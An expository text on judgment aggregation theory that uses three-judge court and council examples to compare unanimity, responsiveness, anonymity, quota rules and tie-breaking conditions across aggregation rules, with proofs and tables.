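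**Individual responsiveness** is a different condition from responsiveness. Eckert and Herzberg (2009), in *It all depends on independence*, require that if the group newly accepts a proposition, at least one member must have newly accepted it too. They call this "extremely natural", but prove that it is equivalent to monotonicity and independence together. Premise-based majority violates it. Suppose the judges submit {p, q, d}, {p, not-q, not-d} and {not-p, not-q, not-d}, so that the court rejects d. If the third judge then accepts q, the court finds a breach (q) and holds the defendant liable (d), although no judge has changed an answer on liability.

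A rule can satisfy individual responsiveness without propositionwise responsiveness, and vice versa. The constant rule is individually responsive, because the group never comes to accept anything new, but it is not propositionwise responsive. The two-output rule is propositionwise but not individually responsive. Mongin (2014), in *A Logical Tour of Judgment Aggregation Theory*, uses "individual responsiveness" more loosely still, for the ideal that the group's judgments should reflect its members' judgments. This ideal conflicts with consistency in the case of the three judges.

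The table compares seven rules for the court. The last one accepts a proposition (p, q or d) only if all three judges accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation.

| Rule | Non-imposition | Propositionwise responsiveness | Each judge sometimes matters | Monotonicity | Individual responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Constant rule | no | no | no | yes | yes |
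| Majority on p, with not-q and not-d fixed | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-output rule | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reversed premise rule | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Premise-based majority | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unanimous "yes" required | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last rule satisfies all five conditions, but its verdict is "liable" in only one of the 64 profiles. A rule can thus be responsive in all these senses and still be heavily biased towards one answer.

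**Positive responsiveness**, which Kenneth May introduced in 1952 for votes between two options, requires that if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, it wins outright. For a rule that never produces ties, this is the same as monotonicity. The two conditions differ when, for example, nine people vote and the result is a tie unless one option gets at least six votes. This rule is monotonic because gaining a vote never hurts an option. It is not positively responsive, because a voter who switches sides and turns a 4–5 vote into 5–4 leaves the result tied. May proved that simple majority voting is the only rule for two options that is positively responsive and treats all voters alike and both options alike. Without positive responsiveness, a rule that always declares a tie would also meet the remaining conditions.

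## Unanimity, and why non-imposition follows from it

An aggregator satisfies *set unanimity* if F(J, ..., J) = {J} for every rational judgment set J. That is, when all members give the same answers to every question, the group adopts those answers and no others. If all three judges submit {p, not-q, not-d}, the court must find that there was a contract, no breach and no liability. Slavkovik thinks it is hard to argue for any other result. Awad and colleagues list this idea first among the ideals that social choice theorists agree on.

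Set unanimity fixes the result for only four of the court's 64 profiles, one for each rational judgment set. The rule that dismisses the claim unless all the judges submit the same set therefore satisfies it. Set unanimity is still much harder to satisfy by accident than non-imposition. If a rule's result for each profile is picked at random from the four sets, the rule has a one in 256 chance of matching the judges in all four unanimous profiles, but it is almost certain to produce each set for at least one profile.

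### From unanimity to non-imposition

Set unanimity implies non-imposition, which requires every rational judgment set to be the sole result for some profile. For any rational judgment set J, if every agent submits J, then set unanimity makes J the sole result.

1. By universal domain, (J, ..., J) is an admissible profile.
2. By set unanimity, F(J, ..., J) = {J}.
3. J is therefore the sole result for at least one profile, so it is reachable.

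Since J could be any rational set, every rational set is reachable. The proof works for any number of members and any constraints between the issues, whatever the rule does when members disagree.

The inference from unanimity to non-imposition needs universal domain. Suppose one of the three judges has a duty to take the defendant's side and so always rejects liability. Then no admissible profile has all three judges submitting {p, q, d}. If the court adopts any set the judges submit unanimously and otherwise dismisses the claim, it satisfies set unanimity in every admissible profile but can never reach {p, q, d}.

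The proof also needs J to be the sole result. A weaker condition would require only that J be among the results when everyone submits it. The rule that returns every rational set for every profile meets this condition, because J is always among them. But if the agenda has at least two rational sets, this rule never returns one alone, so no set is reachable. If the group then breaks the ties by a fixed ranking, it gets a constant rule, which violates even the weaker condition. A rule that satisfies set unanimity still satisfies it after tie-breaking, because a unanimous profile produces no tie.

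### Why distance-based rules follow a unanimous group

The median rule satisfies set unanimity because a judgment set has no disagreements with itself. If all n members submit J, the total for a candidate J' is n × H(J', J), which is zero if J' is J and at least n otherwise. For example, if three judges all submit {p, q, d}, the total is 0 for that set, 6 for each set that accepts only one premise, and 9 for the set that rejects everything.

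The same argument applies to other distance measures. Lang and colleagues require the distance between two judgment sets to be zero only if the sets are identical. The geodesic distance, which counts steps between neighbouring rational sets, meets this requirement. The argument also holds for rules that minimise the largest distance to any member's judgment set instead of the total, because only J has a largest distance of zero from (J, ..., J).

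The argument fails without the requirement. If a court measured disagreement by the verdict alone, any two sets that reject liability would be at distance zero. If all three judges then submitted {p, not-q, not-d}, that set would tie with the two others that reject liability.

### Non-imposition without unanimity

A rule can reach every rational set and still overrule unanimous groups. One such rule works as follows:

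1. Compute the result of the median rule.
2. Break any tie by a fixed ranking of the rational sets.
3. Replace the remaining set K with σ(K), where σ is a fixed reshuffling of the rational sets.

A group can reach any set J if every member submits the set that σ maps to J. The median rule returns only that submitted set, and σ then maps it to J, so the combined rule satisfies non-imposition. But if σ maps J to a different set, a group that unanimously submits J gets that other set.

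For the court, σ might send {p, q, d} to {p, not-q, not-d}, then that set to {not-p, q, not-d}, that one to {not-p, not-q, not-d}, and the last back to {p, q, d}. If all three judges find the defendant liable, the court finds that there was no breach. If all three reject every proposition, the court holds the defendant liable. When the judges are unanimous, the result always differs from the set they submitted, although the rule has no dictator and treats all judges alike. Of the 24 possible reshufflings, only the one that leaves every set in place satisfies set unanimity.

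The reversed premise rule, which adopts the opposite of the majority's answer on each premise, also satisfies non-imposition but not set unanimity. Unlike this rule, the reshuffled median rule doesn't need a division into premises and conclusions, and it gives a counterexample for any agenda with at least two rational sets.

### Agreement on a single issue

Members often agree on one issue while disagreeing on others. *Issue unanimity* requires the group to accept any proposition that every member accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists this among the standard conditions as "unanimity preservation", and many authors call it "unanimity".

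For a resolute rule, issue unanimity implies set unanimity. If everyone submits J, every answer in J is unanimous, so the result must contain all of J. The converse is false. The earlier court, which dismisses the claim unless all the judges submit the same set, satisfies set unanimity but not issue unanimity. If two judges submit {p, q, d} and the third submits {p, not-q, not-d}, all three find that there was a contract, but the court finds that there was none.

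Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) note in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that the two conditions are equivalent if the rule satisfies independence. To see why, suppose everyone accepts p in a profile P, and compare P with (J1, ..., J1), in which everyone submits the first member's set. By set unanimity, the result for (J1, ..., J1) is J1, which contains p. Everyone accepts p in both profiles, so by independence the group also accepts p in P.

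Unanimity implies non-imposition, and a partial converse holds for rules that satisfy independence and monotonicity. Dietrich and List adapt Arrow's argument to show that if such a rule is also propositionwise responsive, it satisfies issue unanimity.

With this result, four properties are equivalent for any resolute rule that satisfies independence and monotonicity, provided members can rationally answer each issue either way. For such a rule, non-imposition implies propositionwise responsiveness, which implies issue unanimity, which implies set unanimity, which implies non-imposition.

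The partial converse needs both independence and monotonicity. The two-output rule returns {p, q, d} if a majority accepts d and rejects everything otherwise. It is monotonic and propositionwise responsive but not independent, and it can overrule a unanimous finding that there was a contract. A rule that adopts the opposite of the majority's answer on each of two unconnected issues is independent but not monotonic. It can reach every combination of answers, but it overrules every unanimous answer.

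### Issue unanimity with ties

Lang and colleagues distinguish two forms of issue unanimity for rules that allow ties. The *strong* form requires a unanimous answer to appear in every tied set, and the *weak* form requires it to appear in at least one. The strong form implies set unanimity and therefore non-imposition. The weak form implies neither, because the rule that always returns every rational set satisfies it.

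Lang and colleagues tested ten rules.

| Rule | How it chooses | Issue unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked agenda | Adopts answers in order of support, skipping any that contradict those already adopted | strong |
| Leximax | Keeps as many as possible of the best-supported answers, then of the next best, and so on | strong |
| Young | Removes as few members as possible until the majority's answers are consistent | strong |
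| Maximal Condorcet | Keeps any consistent part of the majority's answers to which no further majority answer can be added | weak only |
| Maxcard Condorcet | Keeps as many of the majority's answers as possible | neither |
| Median | Minimises total disagreement | neither |
| Minimal profile change | Changes as few individual answers as possible until the majority's answers are consistent | neither |
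| Reversal scoring | Weights each member's answer by how many answers the member would have to change to give it up | neither |
| Total geodesic distance | Minimises the total number of steps to the members' sets | neither |
| Maximum Hamming distance | Minimises the largest number of disagreements with any member | neither |

All ten rules satisfy set unanimity, so they differ only when the members agree on some issues but not on others. Some rules may then reject a unanimous answer because it conflicts with several majority answers at once.

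For example, suppose three councillors all want to keep a spending cap. Four departments have each proposed three projects, and the cap allows each department to carry out at most two. Each councillor opposes one project in each department, and no two councillors oppose the same one. Every project therefore has a two-to-one majority, so majority voting requires the council to keep the cap and carry out all twelve projects, which is impossible.

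The median rule chooses the consistent outcome with the fewest disagreements with the councillors' judgments. Accepting all twelve projects produces 12 disagreements, because each project has one opponent. Abolishing the cap adds three more, for a total of 15. Keeping the cap means cancelling one project in each of the four departments. Each cancellation replaces one disagreement with two, so the total is 16. The median rule therefore abolishes the cap, although all three councillors want to keep it.

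Two other rules in the table do the same. Maxcard Condorcet gives up one majority answer, on the cap, instead of four answers on projects. Minimal profile change alters two councillors' answers on the cap instead of four answers on projects. Those two changes are enough to create a majority against the cap.

The ranked agenda rule keeps the cap because it adopts the answers with the most support first. Each member's own set contains all the unanimous answers, so these answers can never contradict one another and the rule never skips one. Leximax chooses among the ranked agenda rule's results and therefore also keeps them. The Young rule keeps them because removing members cannot break unanimity among the rest. Maximal Condorcet returns 82 tied sets. 81 keep the cap and one abolishes it, so the rule satisfies only the weak form.

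Minimising the largest distance fails for a different reason, because a compromise between two members can go against the only judgment they share. In an example from Lang and colleagues, one member accepts p, q, r and s, and the other rejects all four. The fifth proposition is, in effect, that p, q, r and s are all true or all false, and both members accept it. If the group adopts either member's set, the other member disagrees with it on four propositions. If the group accepts two of the first four propositions and rejects the other two, each member disagrees with it on only three, including the fifth. The rule therefore returns the six sets of this kind, all of which reject the fifth proposition.

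Lang and colleagues were surprised that reversal scoring fails unanimity, because it generalises the Borda rule from voting theory. The Borda rule gives candidates points for their places in each voter's ranking, and it always ranks one candidate above another if every voter does.

### Three judges with three different reasons

Premise-based majority can also overrule a unanimous verdict. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) gives the example of a claim for damages with three premises: the defendant had a duty to take care (p), behaved negligently (q), and caused damage by doing so (r). The defendant owes damages (d) exactly when all three hold. Each of the three judges rejects a different premise, so all of them reject d, but each premise is accepted two to one, so premise-based majority accepts d.

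| | p (duty) | q (negligence) | r (causation) | d (damages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Premise-based majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each premise wins by two votes to one, so the court awards damages although every judge would refuse them. This happens in only six of the 512 possible profiles, but the rule awards damages in 64, so nearly a tenth of its awards go against all three judges.

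It can't happen in the contract case, which has only two premises. Any two majorities share at least one member, and a judge who accepts both premises also accepts liability. With three premises, the three majorities may have no judge in common.

Dietrich and Mongin (2007), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, generalise the example using minimal contradictions. These are inconsistent sets of propositions that become consistent if any one proposition is removed, such as {p, q, r, not-d}. If a minimal contradiction contains at least three premises and at least one other proposition, premise-based majority overrules a unanimous judgment in some profile, unless the group has two or four members. Dietrich and Mongin consider respecting unanimity on the premises a basic requirement, but say that respecting it on other propositions is "more like a hope".

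The median rule preserves the judges' verdict in this case. The three submitted sets tie for the fewest total disagreements, with 4 each, compared with 5 for each set that accepts only one premise and 6 for the sets that accept everything or reject everything. All three submitted sets reject damages, so the verdict is clear, but the tie leaves the court without a clear reason for it. To give one, the court must choose which premise to reject, even though two of the three judges accept each premise.

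Another solution is to accept a premise only if more than two thirds of the judges do. If all three premises pass this test, fewer than a third of the judges reject each one, so at least one judge accepts them all and awards damages. In a court of three, every premise therefore needs a unanimous vote. For the profile in the table, the court would reject all three premises and the claim.

Nehring shows that changing the threshold does not always help. Suppose a decision is positive if at least L of K premises hold, where L is more than one and less than K. If the decision requires two of three premises, majority voting on the premises never overrules a unanimous verdict. But with four or more premises, every non-dictatorial rule that decides each premise separately, is monotonic and respects unanimity on the premises overrules a unanimous verdict in some profile. Deciding premises separately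 also causes trouble when different experts have authority over different premises.

A group can avoid the conflict by using a *maxmin rule*, which chooses a judgment set whose least popular answer has as much support as possible. A candidate set that contradicts a unanimous judgment contains an answer with no support. It can never win, because every answer in a submitted set has at least one supporter. The maxmin rule therefore satisfies even strong issue unanimity.

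The drawback is that the group's answer on one premise can depend on the members' answers on another. Nehring illustrates this with seven judges and a claim for damages that requires only duty and negligence. Two judges accept both premises, two accept only negligence, and three accept only duty. Majorities accept duty by 5–2 and negligence by 4–3, but reject damages by 5–2. These answers are inconsistent, so under the maxmin rule the group gives up the one with the least support and finds no negligence. If two of the judges who accepted only duty now reject it, duty loses its majority and the group finds the defendant negligent, although no judge has changed their answer on negligence. Nehring suspects that the original finding of no negligence was merely a rationalisation of the decision to refuse damages.

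### Agreement for incompatible reasons

It seems odd for a group to reach a conclusion that every member rejects. If the members know one another's judgments, the group cannot justify overruling them by pointing to information they lack. But the three judges in the damages case disagree about why the claim should fail, since each rejects a premise that the other two accept.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) calls agreement without shared reasons *spurious unanimity*. The paper, which he wrote in 1997, is about preferences and challenges the principle that society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. *Philippe Mongin*, an account of his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident.

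Mongin argues that a shared preference alone does not give an outside observer a reason to rank one option above another. People may all want a bridge, for instance, without having considered how it will redirect trade. The observer therefore has to consider people's reasons as well as their preferences. Mongin holds that if people agree for different reasons, their agreement has "no normative standing", even if each person is rational and has a good reason.

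This objection applies less to set unanimity than to issue unanimity. Members who submit the same judgment set agree on every reason on the agenda, but they may still disagree about reasons that are not on it. Three judges might all find that there was no contract, one because the signature was forged, another because the terms were too vague, and the third because the offer had expired. If the court added these three questions to its agenda, the judges would no longer submit the same set. Whether an agreement counts as set unanimity or only as issue unanimity can therefore depend on how finely the agenda divides the question.

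Recent research on spurious unanimity still mostly concerns preferences and beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people who don't have exact probabilities in mind and consider one option at least as good as another only if this holds under every probability they find plausible. In the paper's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one of two possible futures, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other these values are reversed. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for each future.

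Neither politician can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. Ann might gain from the reform if the future that favours her has a probability of 80%, and Bob might gain if the other future does. But the reform's average value to them is −20 in both futures, so a society that gives them equal weight should prefer the status quo. Their agreement comes from combining opposite interests with opposite probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura prove that respecting all agreements of this kind usually means ignoring some people's interests altogether. They propose respecting them only when people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes. A similar restriction for judgments would protect a unanimous conclusion only when the members also agree on the premises that support it.

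Nehring thinks how much weight unanimity carries depends on whose interests are at stake. Suppose two people consider an investment that will return ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. The first person gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the second gives them 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, just below the 10% needed to break even. But if they average their probabilities for each event, they get 50% for both and a 25% chance of success, which makes the investment look excellent.

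Nehring finds the case for respecting their refusal strong if the money is their own. Overruling them would be paternalistic, and people arguably have a right to make their own mistakes. But if they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences carry no weight of their own, and their judgments matter only as information about what is best for the child. Trustees also have no right to make mistakes at the child's expense. Nehring therefore thinks that the trustees may be right to invest, even though either would be right to refuse as sole trustee.

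Judges are in a similar position to the trustees. Nehring argues that if the premises are independent of one another and the judges have no separate evidence about the conclusion, their verdicts add no information beyond their judgments on the premises. Suppose that in the damages case two judges had accepted all three premises and the third had rejected them all. The vote on each premise would still be 2–1, but two of the three judges would now award damages. The two profiles differ only in how the votes on the premises are distributed among the judges.

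A calculation supports this argument. Suppose each premise is initially as likely to be true as false, and each judge has an independent 80% chance of being right about it. After a 2–1 vote in favour, a premise has an 80% chance of being true, so the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The court would be slightly more likely to be right if it awarded damages, even if all three judges would refuse them. If each judge is right only 70% of the time, the chance falls to 34%, and the court should refuse damages even if two of the three judges would award them. In both cases, the probability depends on the votes on the premises and is the same whether the judges reject damages unanimously or favour them 2–1.

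Nehring considers members who have already shared everything they know and still disagree, and does not rely on such calculations, which treat disagreement as a sign that the judges have different information. An important limit of the argument is that members may have direct evidence about the conclusion. A trustee who has seen many similar investments fail, for example, has evidence about the chance of success that doesn't come from judging the two events separately. When members have such evidence, their agreement on the conclusion carries information that a vote on the premises would miss.

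## Anonymity: results that ignore who said what

The calculation about damages used only the number of judges who accepted each premise, and it made no difference which judges they were. An aggregator satisfies *anonymity* if it ignores names in the same way: rearranging which member submitted which judgment set never changes the result. In symbols, for every profile (J1, ..., Jn) and every permutation π of the members, which is a way of reordering them,

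F(Jπ(1), ..., Jπ(n)) = F(J1, ..., Jn).

We can test a rule for anonymity by swapping only two members at a time, because any reordering is a series of swaps. For example, the three judges could submit the sets of the standard profile in six orders, and an anonymous rule must give the same result for all six.

Equivalently, a rule is anonymous if its result depends only on how many members submitted each judgment set. Two profiles with the same counts can differ only in who submitted which set, so an anonymous rule gives them the same result. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) defines anonymity this way, comparing profiles by their histograms, which are lists of these counts. The court's 64 profiles have only 20 histograms: four where the judges are unanimous, twelve where exactly two agree, and four where all three differ. With nine judges, there are 262,144 profiles and 220 histograms.

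Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote, whether or not the votes are secret. A group can apply an anonymous rule to a show of hands, where everyone sees who votes for what. A secret vote can also use a rule that isn't anonymous, for example if a clerk collects sealed answers, counts the presiding judge's twice and announces only the result. Secrecy guarantees anonymity only if even the person counting the votes cannot tell whose they are. An anonymous rule can also reveal how people voted. If liability requires all three judges to agree, a finding of liability reveals every judge's vote.

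### Counting the votes on each issue

Under anonymity alone, the group's answer on p can depend on how many members submitted each complete judgment set. If the rule also satisfies independence, the answer depends only on how many members accept p. To see why, take two profiles P and P' in which equally many members accept p, though perhaps not the same ones.

1. Reorder P so that the members who accept p are the same as in P'. By anonymity, the result for P does not change.
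2. Every member now gives the same answer on p in both profiles. By independence, the group does too.

Endriss expresses this in terms of winning coalitions, which are the sets of members who get p accepted if they accept it and nobody else does. Three judges can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one, so independence alone leaves 2^8 = 256 ways to decide when the court accepts p. Anonymity makes coalitions of the same size win or lose together, which leaves 2^4 = 16.

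Some of these 16 are strange. A court could accept p whenever an odd number of judges accept it, so that a second vote for p would defeat it and a third would make it pass again. Monotonicity excludes such rules. Dietrich and List (2007) proved in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* that the rules satisfying universal domain, anonymity, independence, monotonicity and propositionwise responsiveness are exactly the *quota rules*. A quota rule gives each proposition p a threshold m(p) between 1 and n, and the group accepts p if at least m(p) members do. The theorem does not require the group's judgments to be rational. Thresholds can differ between propositions, and many bodies require more support for a constitutional amendment than for an ordinary law.

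The thresholds for p and not-p must add up to n + 1 for the group to accept exactly one of them. Connected issues impose further limits. In a minimal contradiction of k propositions, such as {p, q, not-d} for the court, each member rejects at least one proposition, so the members' acceptances total at most n(k − 1). If the thresholds add up to more than that, the group can never accept all k propositions. Dietrich and List show that a quota rule is consistent exactly when its thresholds pass this test for every minimal contradiction. For the three judges, the thresholds for p, q and not-d must total at least 7, but majority voting sets each at 2, for a total of 6.

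Only one set of thresholds works for the court:

- The contradiction {not-p, d} requires m(not-p) + m(d) to exceed 3. Since m(not-p) = 4 − m(p), the threshold for d must be at least as high as the one for p. By the same argument, it must be at least as high as the one for q.
- The contradiction {p, q, not-d} requires m(p) + m(q) to be at least m(d) + 3. Since m(q) is no higher than m(d), m(p) must be 3, and so must m(q) and m(d).

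The court must therefore require unanimity to find a contract, a breach or liability, while a single judge can reject any of them. Dietrich and List find the same structure in an example where a government votes on whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether such weapons would require action. The government would accept that the weapons exist only if all its members did, but would accept taking action if at least one member did. Dietrich and List call this "a questionable aggregation rule".

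### Why an anonymous rule has no dictator

Anonymity implies non-dictatorship if there are at least two members and at least two rational judgment sets, J and J'. Suppose member i were a dictator under an anonymous rule. If i submits J and everyone else submits J', the result is J. If i then swaps judgment sets with another member, the result must change to J' because i is a dictator, but anonymity requires it to remain J. An anonymous rule therefore cannot have a dictator.

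1. Take a profile in which i submits J and another member, k, submits J'. Since i is a dictator, the result is {J}.
2. Let i and k swap their sets. Now i submits J', so the result is {J'}.
3. The second profile is a reordering of the first, so anonymity requires the same result for both. But J and J' are different, so there can be no dictator.

Both assumptions are necessary. In a group of one, adopting the only member's judgment set is dictatorial but also anonymous, since there is nobody to swap with. If the constraints leave only one rational judgment set, every rule always returns it, so every member counts as a dictator.

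Awad and colleagues describe non-dictatorship as a weakening of anonymity, and it is considerably weaker. Near-dictatorship, the reshuffled one-person rule and a veto for judge 1 alone all satisfy non-dictatorship but violate anonymity. Anonymity does allow powers that everyone shares. If one member has a veto on a proposition under an anonymous rule, the same kind of swap shows that every member has that veto. For example, each judge has a veto on liability when all the judges must agree to it.

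A rule without a dictator need not be anonymous. A *split-by-premise rule*, for example, lets judge 1 decide p and judge 2 decide q. This rule has no dictator, and it clears the defendant in the standard profile because judge 2 rejects q. If these two judges swap their judgment sets, judge 1 still accepts p but judge 2 now accepts q, so the defendant is liable even though the three judgment sets are the same as before.

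This rule satisfies set unanimity and therefore non-imposition, so anonymity does not follow from the other three basic properties together. The rule belongs to the class of premise-based rules that Dietrich and Mongin study, in which a group decides each premise separately but not necessarily by majority. The rule can also overrule a unanimous verdict. If judge 1 accepts only p, judge 2 accepts only q and judge 3 rejects liability, the court finds the defendant liable although all three judges reject liability.

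A rule can violate anonymity without favouring anyone. Suppose nine judges sit in three panels of three, each panel votes by majority on a single issue, and the majority of panels decides. Every judge has the same role, but four "yes" votes win if two panels have two each, and lose if one panel has three and another has one. Swapping the votes of two judges on different panels can therefore change the result, so the rule isn't anonymous.

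### Equal treatment without equal influence

An anonymous rule can give some members more influence than others in a particular profile, as long as that influence depends on the judgments submitted and not on who submitted them. The most-representative-member rule copies one member's entire judgment set. A milder rule could give extra weight to members who agree with someone else. In the damages case, for example, the court could decide each premise by majority, but count a judge's answers twice if another judge submitted exactly the same judgment set. It would reject a premise with equal weight on both sides.

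| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Judge 2 | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| Judge 4 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Judge 5 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

With equal weights, each of the three premises has a majority and the court awards damages. With the extra weight, duty loses by 4 to 3 and the claim fails. Judge 4 has more weight than judge 1, but if they swapped judgment sets, they would also swap weights and the result would be the same. Anonymity requires only that such swaps leave the result unchanged, so it doesn't limit how unequal the judges' influence can be in a given case.

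Attaching weights to named members usually breaks anonymity, but not always. Suppose three judges decide a single issue with 2, 2 and 1 votes, and an answer needs a majority of the five votes to win. Any two judges together have a majority and no judge has one alone, so this is simple majority voting. Weights of 99, 99 and 1 would have the same effect. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first judge would have a majority alone and would therefore be a dictator. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) point out in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* that a weighted majority rule without negative weights is anonymous only if it amounts to simple majority voting with an anonymous way of breaking ties.

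Their point concerns votes on a single issue. Weights of 2, 2 and 1 do affect the result if the court uses them in the median rule, multiplying each judge's disagreements by that judge's weight. For the standard profile, the totals are 6 for {p, q, d}, 6 for {p, not-q, not-d}, 8 for {not-p, q, not-d} and 9 for the set that rejects everything, so judge 3's set drops out of the three-way tie. If judges 1 and 3 swap sets, {p, q, d} drops out instead, and the court cannot find the defendant liable.

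Power can also lie with whoever organises the vote. In a *sequential quota rule*, the group takes the issues one at a time and votes only on those that its earlier answers leave open. For any fixed order of issues, this rule is anonymous. But if the three judges vote by majority in the standard profile, the order determines the result:

- Contract, then breach: the court accepts both and must find the defendant liable.
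- Liability, then contract: the court rejects liability, accepts the contract and must deny the breach.
- Liability, then breach: the court rejects liability, accepts the breach and must deny the contract.

A presiding judge who knows the others' opinions and may set the order of voting can therefore obtain any of the three results. Dietrich and List give a similar warning about the government in their example. It decides against action if it votes first on whether the weapons exist, but if it votes first on the action, it infers from its own wish to act that the weapons exist.

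### Ties between members and between answers

Suppose two members vote on a single issue, and one says "yes" and the other "no". If they swap answers, anonymity requires the result to stay the same. But the swap also turns every "yes" into a "no" and every "no" into a "yes", so a rule that treats both answers alike must reverse the result. With two members, then, no rule that always returns a single "yes" or "no" can be anonymous and also treat both answers alike.

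| Rule for a split vote | Member 1 "yes", member 2 "no" | Member 1 "no", member 2 "yes" | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a tie | tie | tie | a single result |
| Default answer "no" | no | no | equal treatment of answers |
| Casting vote for member 1 | yes | no | anonymity |

The same problem arises in any group with an even number of members. Endriss and colleagues note that it does not depend on logical connections between issues, since it can arise with only one issue. A coin toss gives both members and both answers an equal chance, but the same votes can then produce different results, so the result is no longer a function of the profile.

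With more than two options, an odd number of voters may not be enough. Awad and colleagues cite the exact condition for elections. A rule can treat voters alike, treat candidates alike and always name one winner unless the number of candidates is a sum of divisors, other than 1, of the number of voters. With three candidates, no such rule exists when the number of voters is a multiple of three. With five candidates, none exists when the number of voters is a multiple of five, or a multiple of six, because 5 = 2 + 3 and both 2 and 3 divide six.

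Connected issues can create a clash even with three judges and yes-or-no answers. Exchanging p and q leaves the court's doctrine unchanged, because liability still requires both. In the standard profile, the exchange swaps judge 2's set with judge 3's and leaves judge 1's unchanged. A rule that treats the judges alike and the two premises alike must therefore return the same result after the exchange. Of the three sets that tie under the median rule, {p, q, d} is the only one that such a rule can select alone. Selecting either of the others alone would favour a judge or a premise. The court can still follow the majority's verdict without favouring either if it leaves those two sets tied, since both reject liability.

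In *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, Feys (2026) develops a general theory that covers votes, chess tournaments and sports leagues. Feys calls a rule "anonymous" if it treats the tied items equally, and here those items would be the judgment sets, not the judges. The paper proves that if the data contain even one case where two items are interchangeable, no rule can treat the items alike and always produce a strict ranking. Some ties can be broken using the data, but the rest require something from outside it, such as drawing lots or alphabetical order.

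A fixed ranking of the judgment sets is one such outside device. It keeps anonymity because reordering the members leaves the same sets tied, so the ranking selects the same one. However, it favours some answers over others. If the court ranks {not-p, q, not-d} first, for example, it will find that there was no contract whenever that set is among those tied.

A casting vote, by contrast, violates anonymity. If judge 1's set wins whenever it is among the tied sets, the standard profile yields {p, q, d}, but it yields {p, not-q, not-d} after judges 1 and 2 swap sets. A seniority list for breaking ties violates anonymity for the same reason. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), a survey of methods for electing committees, finds that only one of its methods is not anonymous, because it breaks ties by a fixed order of voters. Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *Breaking ties in collective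 decision making*, look for tie-breaking rules that satisfy weakened versions of both kinds of equal treatment.

According to Nakada and colleagues, the United States Senate, the Australian House of Representatives and Japan's National Diet have a casting vote, while a tie preserves the status quo in the British House of Commons, the New Zealand House of Representatives and the Australian Senate. A casting vote gives a presiding officer who already has an ordinary vote slightly more weight than the other members. An officer who votes only to break ties has almost no weight, but still has a different role from the other members.

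Nakada and colleagues also identify a drawback of the anonymous option. They want a rule under which, however votes are distributed, at least one person gets the answer they voted for more than half the time. No anonymous rule achieves this for an even number of voters. Suppose four people always split two against two, with all six possible splits equally likely, and ties preserve the status quo. Each person then wins exactly half the time. Giving a chair the casting vote meets the requirement, but only because the chair wins every tie, and the other three each see their chance of winning fall to one in three.

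### Reasons for ignoring names

Endriss and colleagues call anonymity "very appealing and uncontroversial" for judgment aggregation and keep it throughout their analysis, but they consider independence and equal treatment of propositions much more debatable. Three reasons support their confidence in anonymity, setting aside whether some members judge better than others.

The first reason for anonymity is equal standing. Dietrich and List describe anonymity as giving equal consideration to everyone's judgment set. List and Pettit report a related view among deliberative democrats, who want groups to settle shared questions by open discussion and hold that all members should be equally entitled to take part in the decision. An equal right to take part is not quite the same as an equal vote, since a member's vote can count for less than others'. But a group that gives a member less weight owes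 that member an explanation, and an anonymous rule avoids the need for one by giving everyone equal weight.

The argument from equal standing is strongest when members decide about their own affairs, as when employees who own their company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Judges decide about other people's affairs, and a defendant has an obvious interest in the court getting the case right but not in the judges having equal power. For courts and expert panels, the argument therefore has to depend more on relations among colleagues, or on public trust in a body whose members count equally.

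Simplicity is a more modest reason to want anonymity, but it applies to any group. The result of an anonymous rule depends only on the tally of judgment sets, so members can hand in unsigned papers and anyone with the tally can check the result. The rule is also shorter to write out in full, because it needs one entry for each possible tally instead of one for each profile.

Anonymity also lets a group vote without first agreeing on whose votes should count for more. Members may disagree about that more bitterly than about the case itself, and if they voted on the weights, they would need a rule for that vote, which raises the same question. A group can give members different roles without ranking them, for instance by drawing lots to decide which judge handles which premise, but the verdict can then depend on who drew which premise.

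## Which combinations of the properties are possible

Each of the four basic properties can hold or fail, which makes sixteen combinations, but only seven are possible for the court. The other nine are impossible because set unanimity implies non-imposition, anonymity implies non-dictatorship, and a dictatorship satisfies both set unanimity and non-imposition. The table gives one rule for each possible combination.

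| | Non-imposition and set unanimity | Non-imposition only | Set unanimity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-dictatorship and anonymity** | Median rule with a fixed ranking for ties | Reversed premise rule | impossible | Constant rule |
| **Non-dictatorship only** | Near-dictatorship | Reshuffled one-person rule | impossible | Judge 1 picks one of two sets |
| **Anonymity only** | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |
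| **Neither** | Dictatorship | impossible | impossible | impossible |

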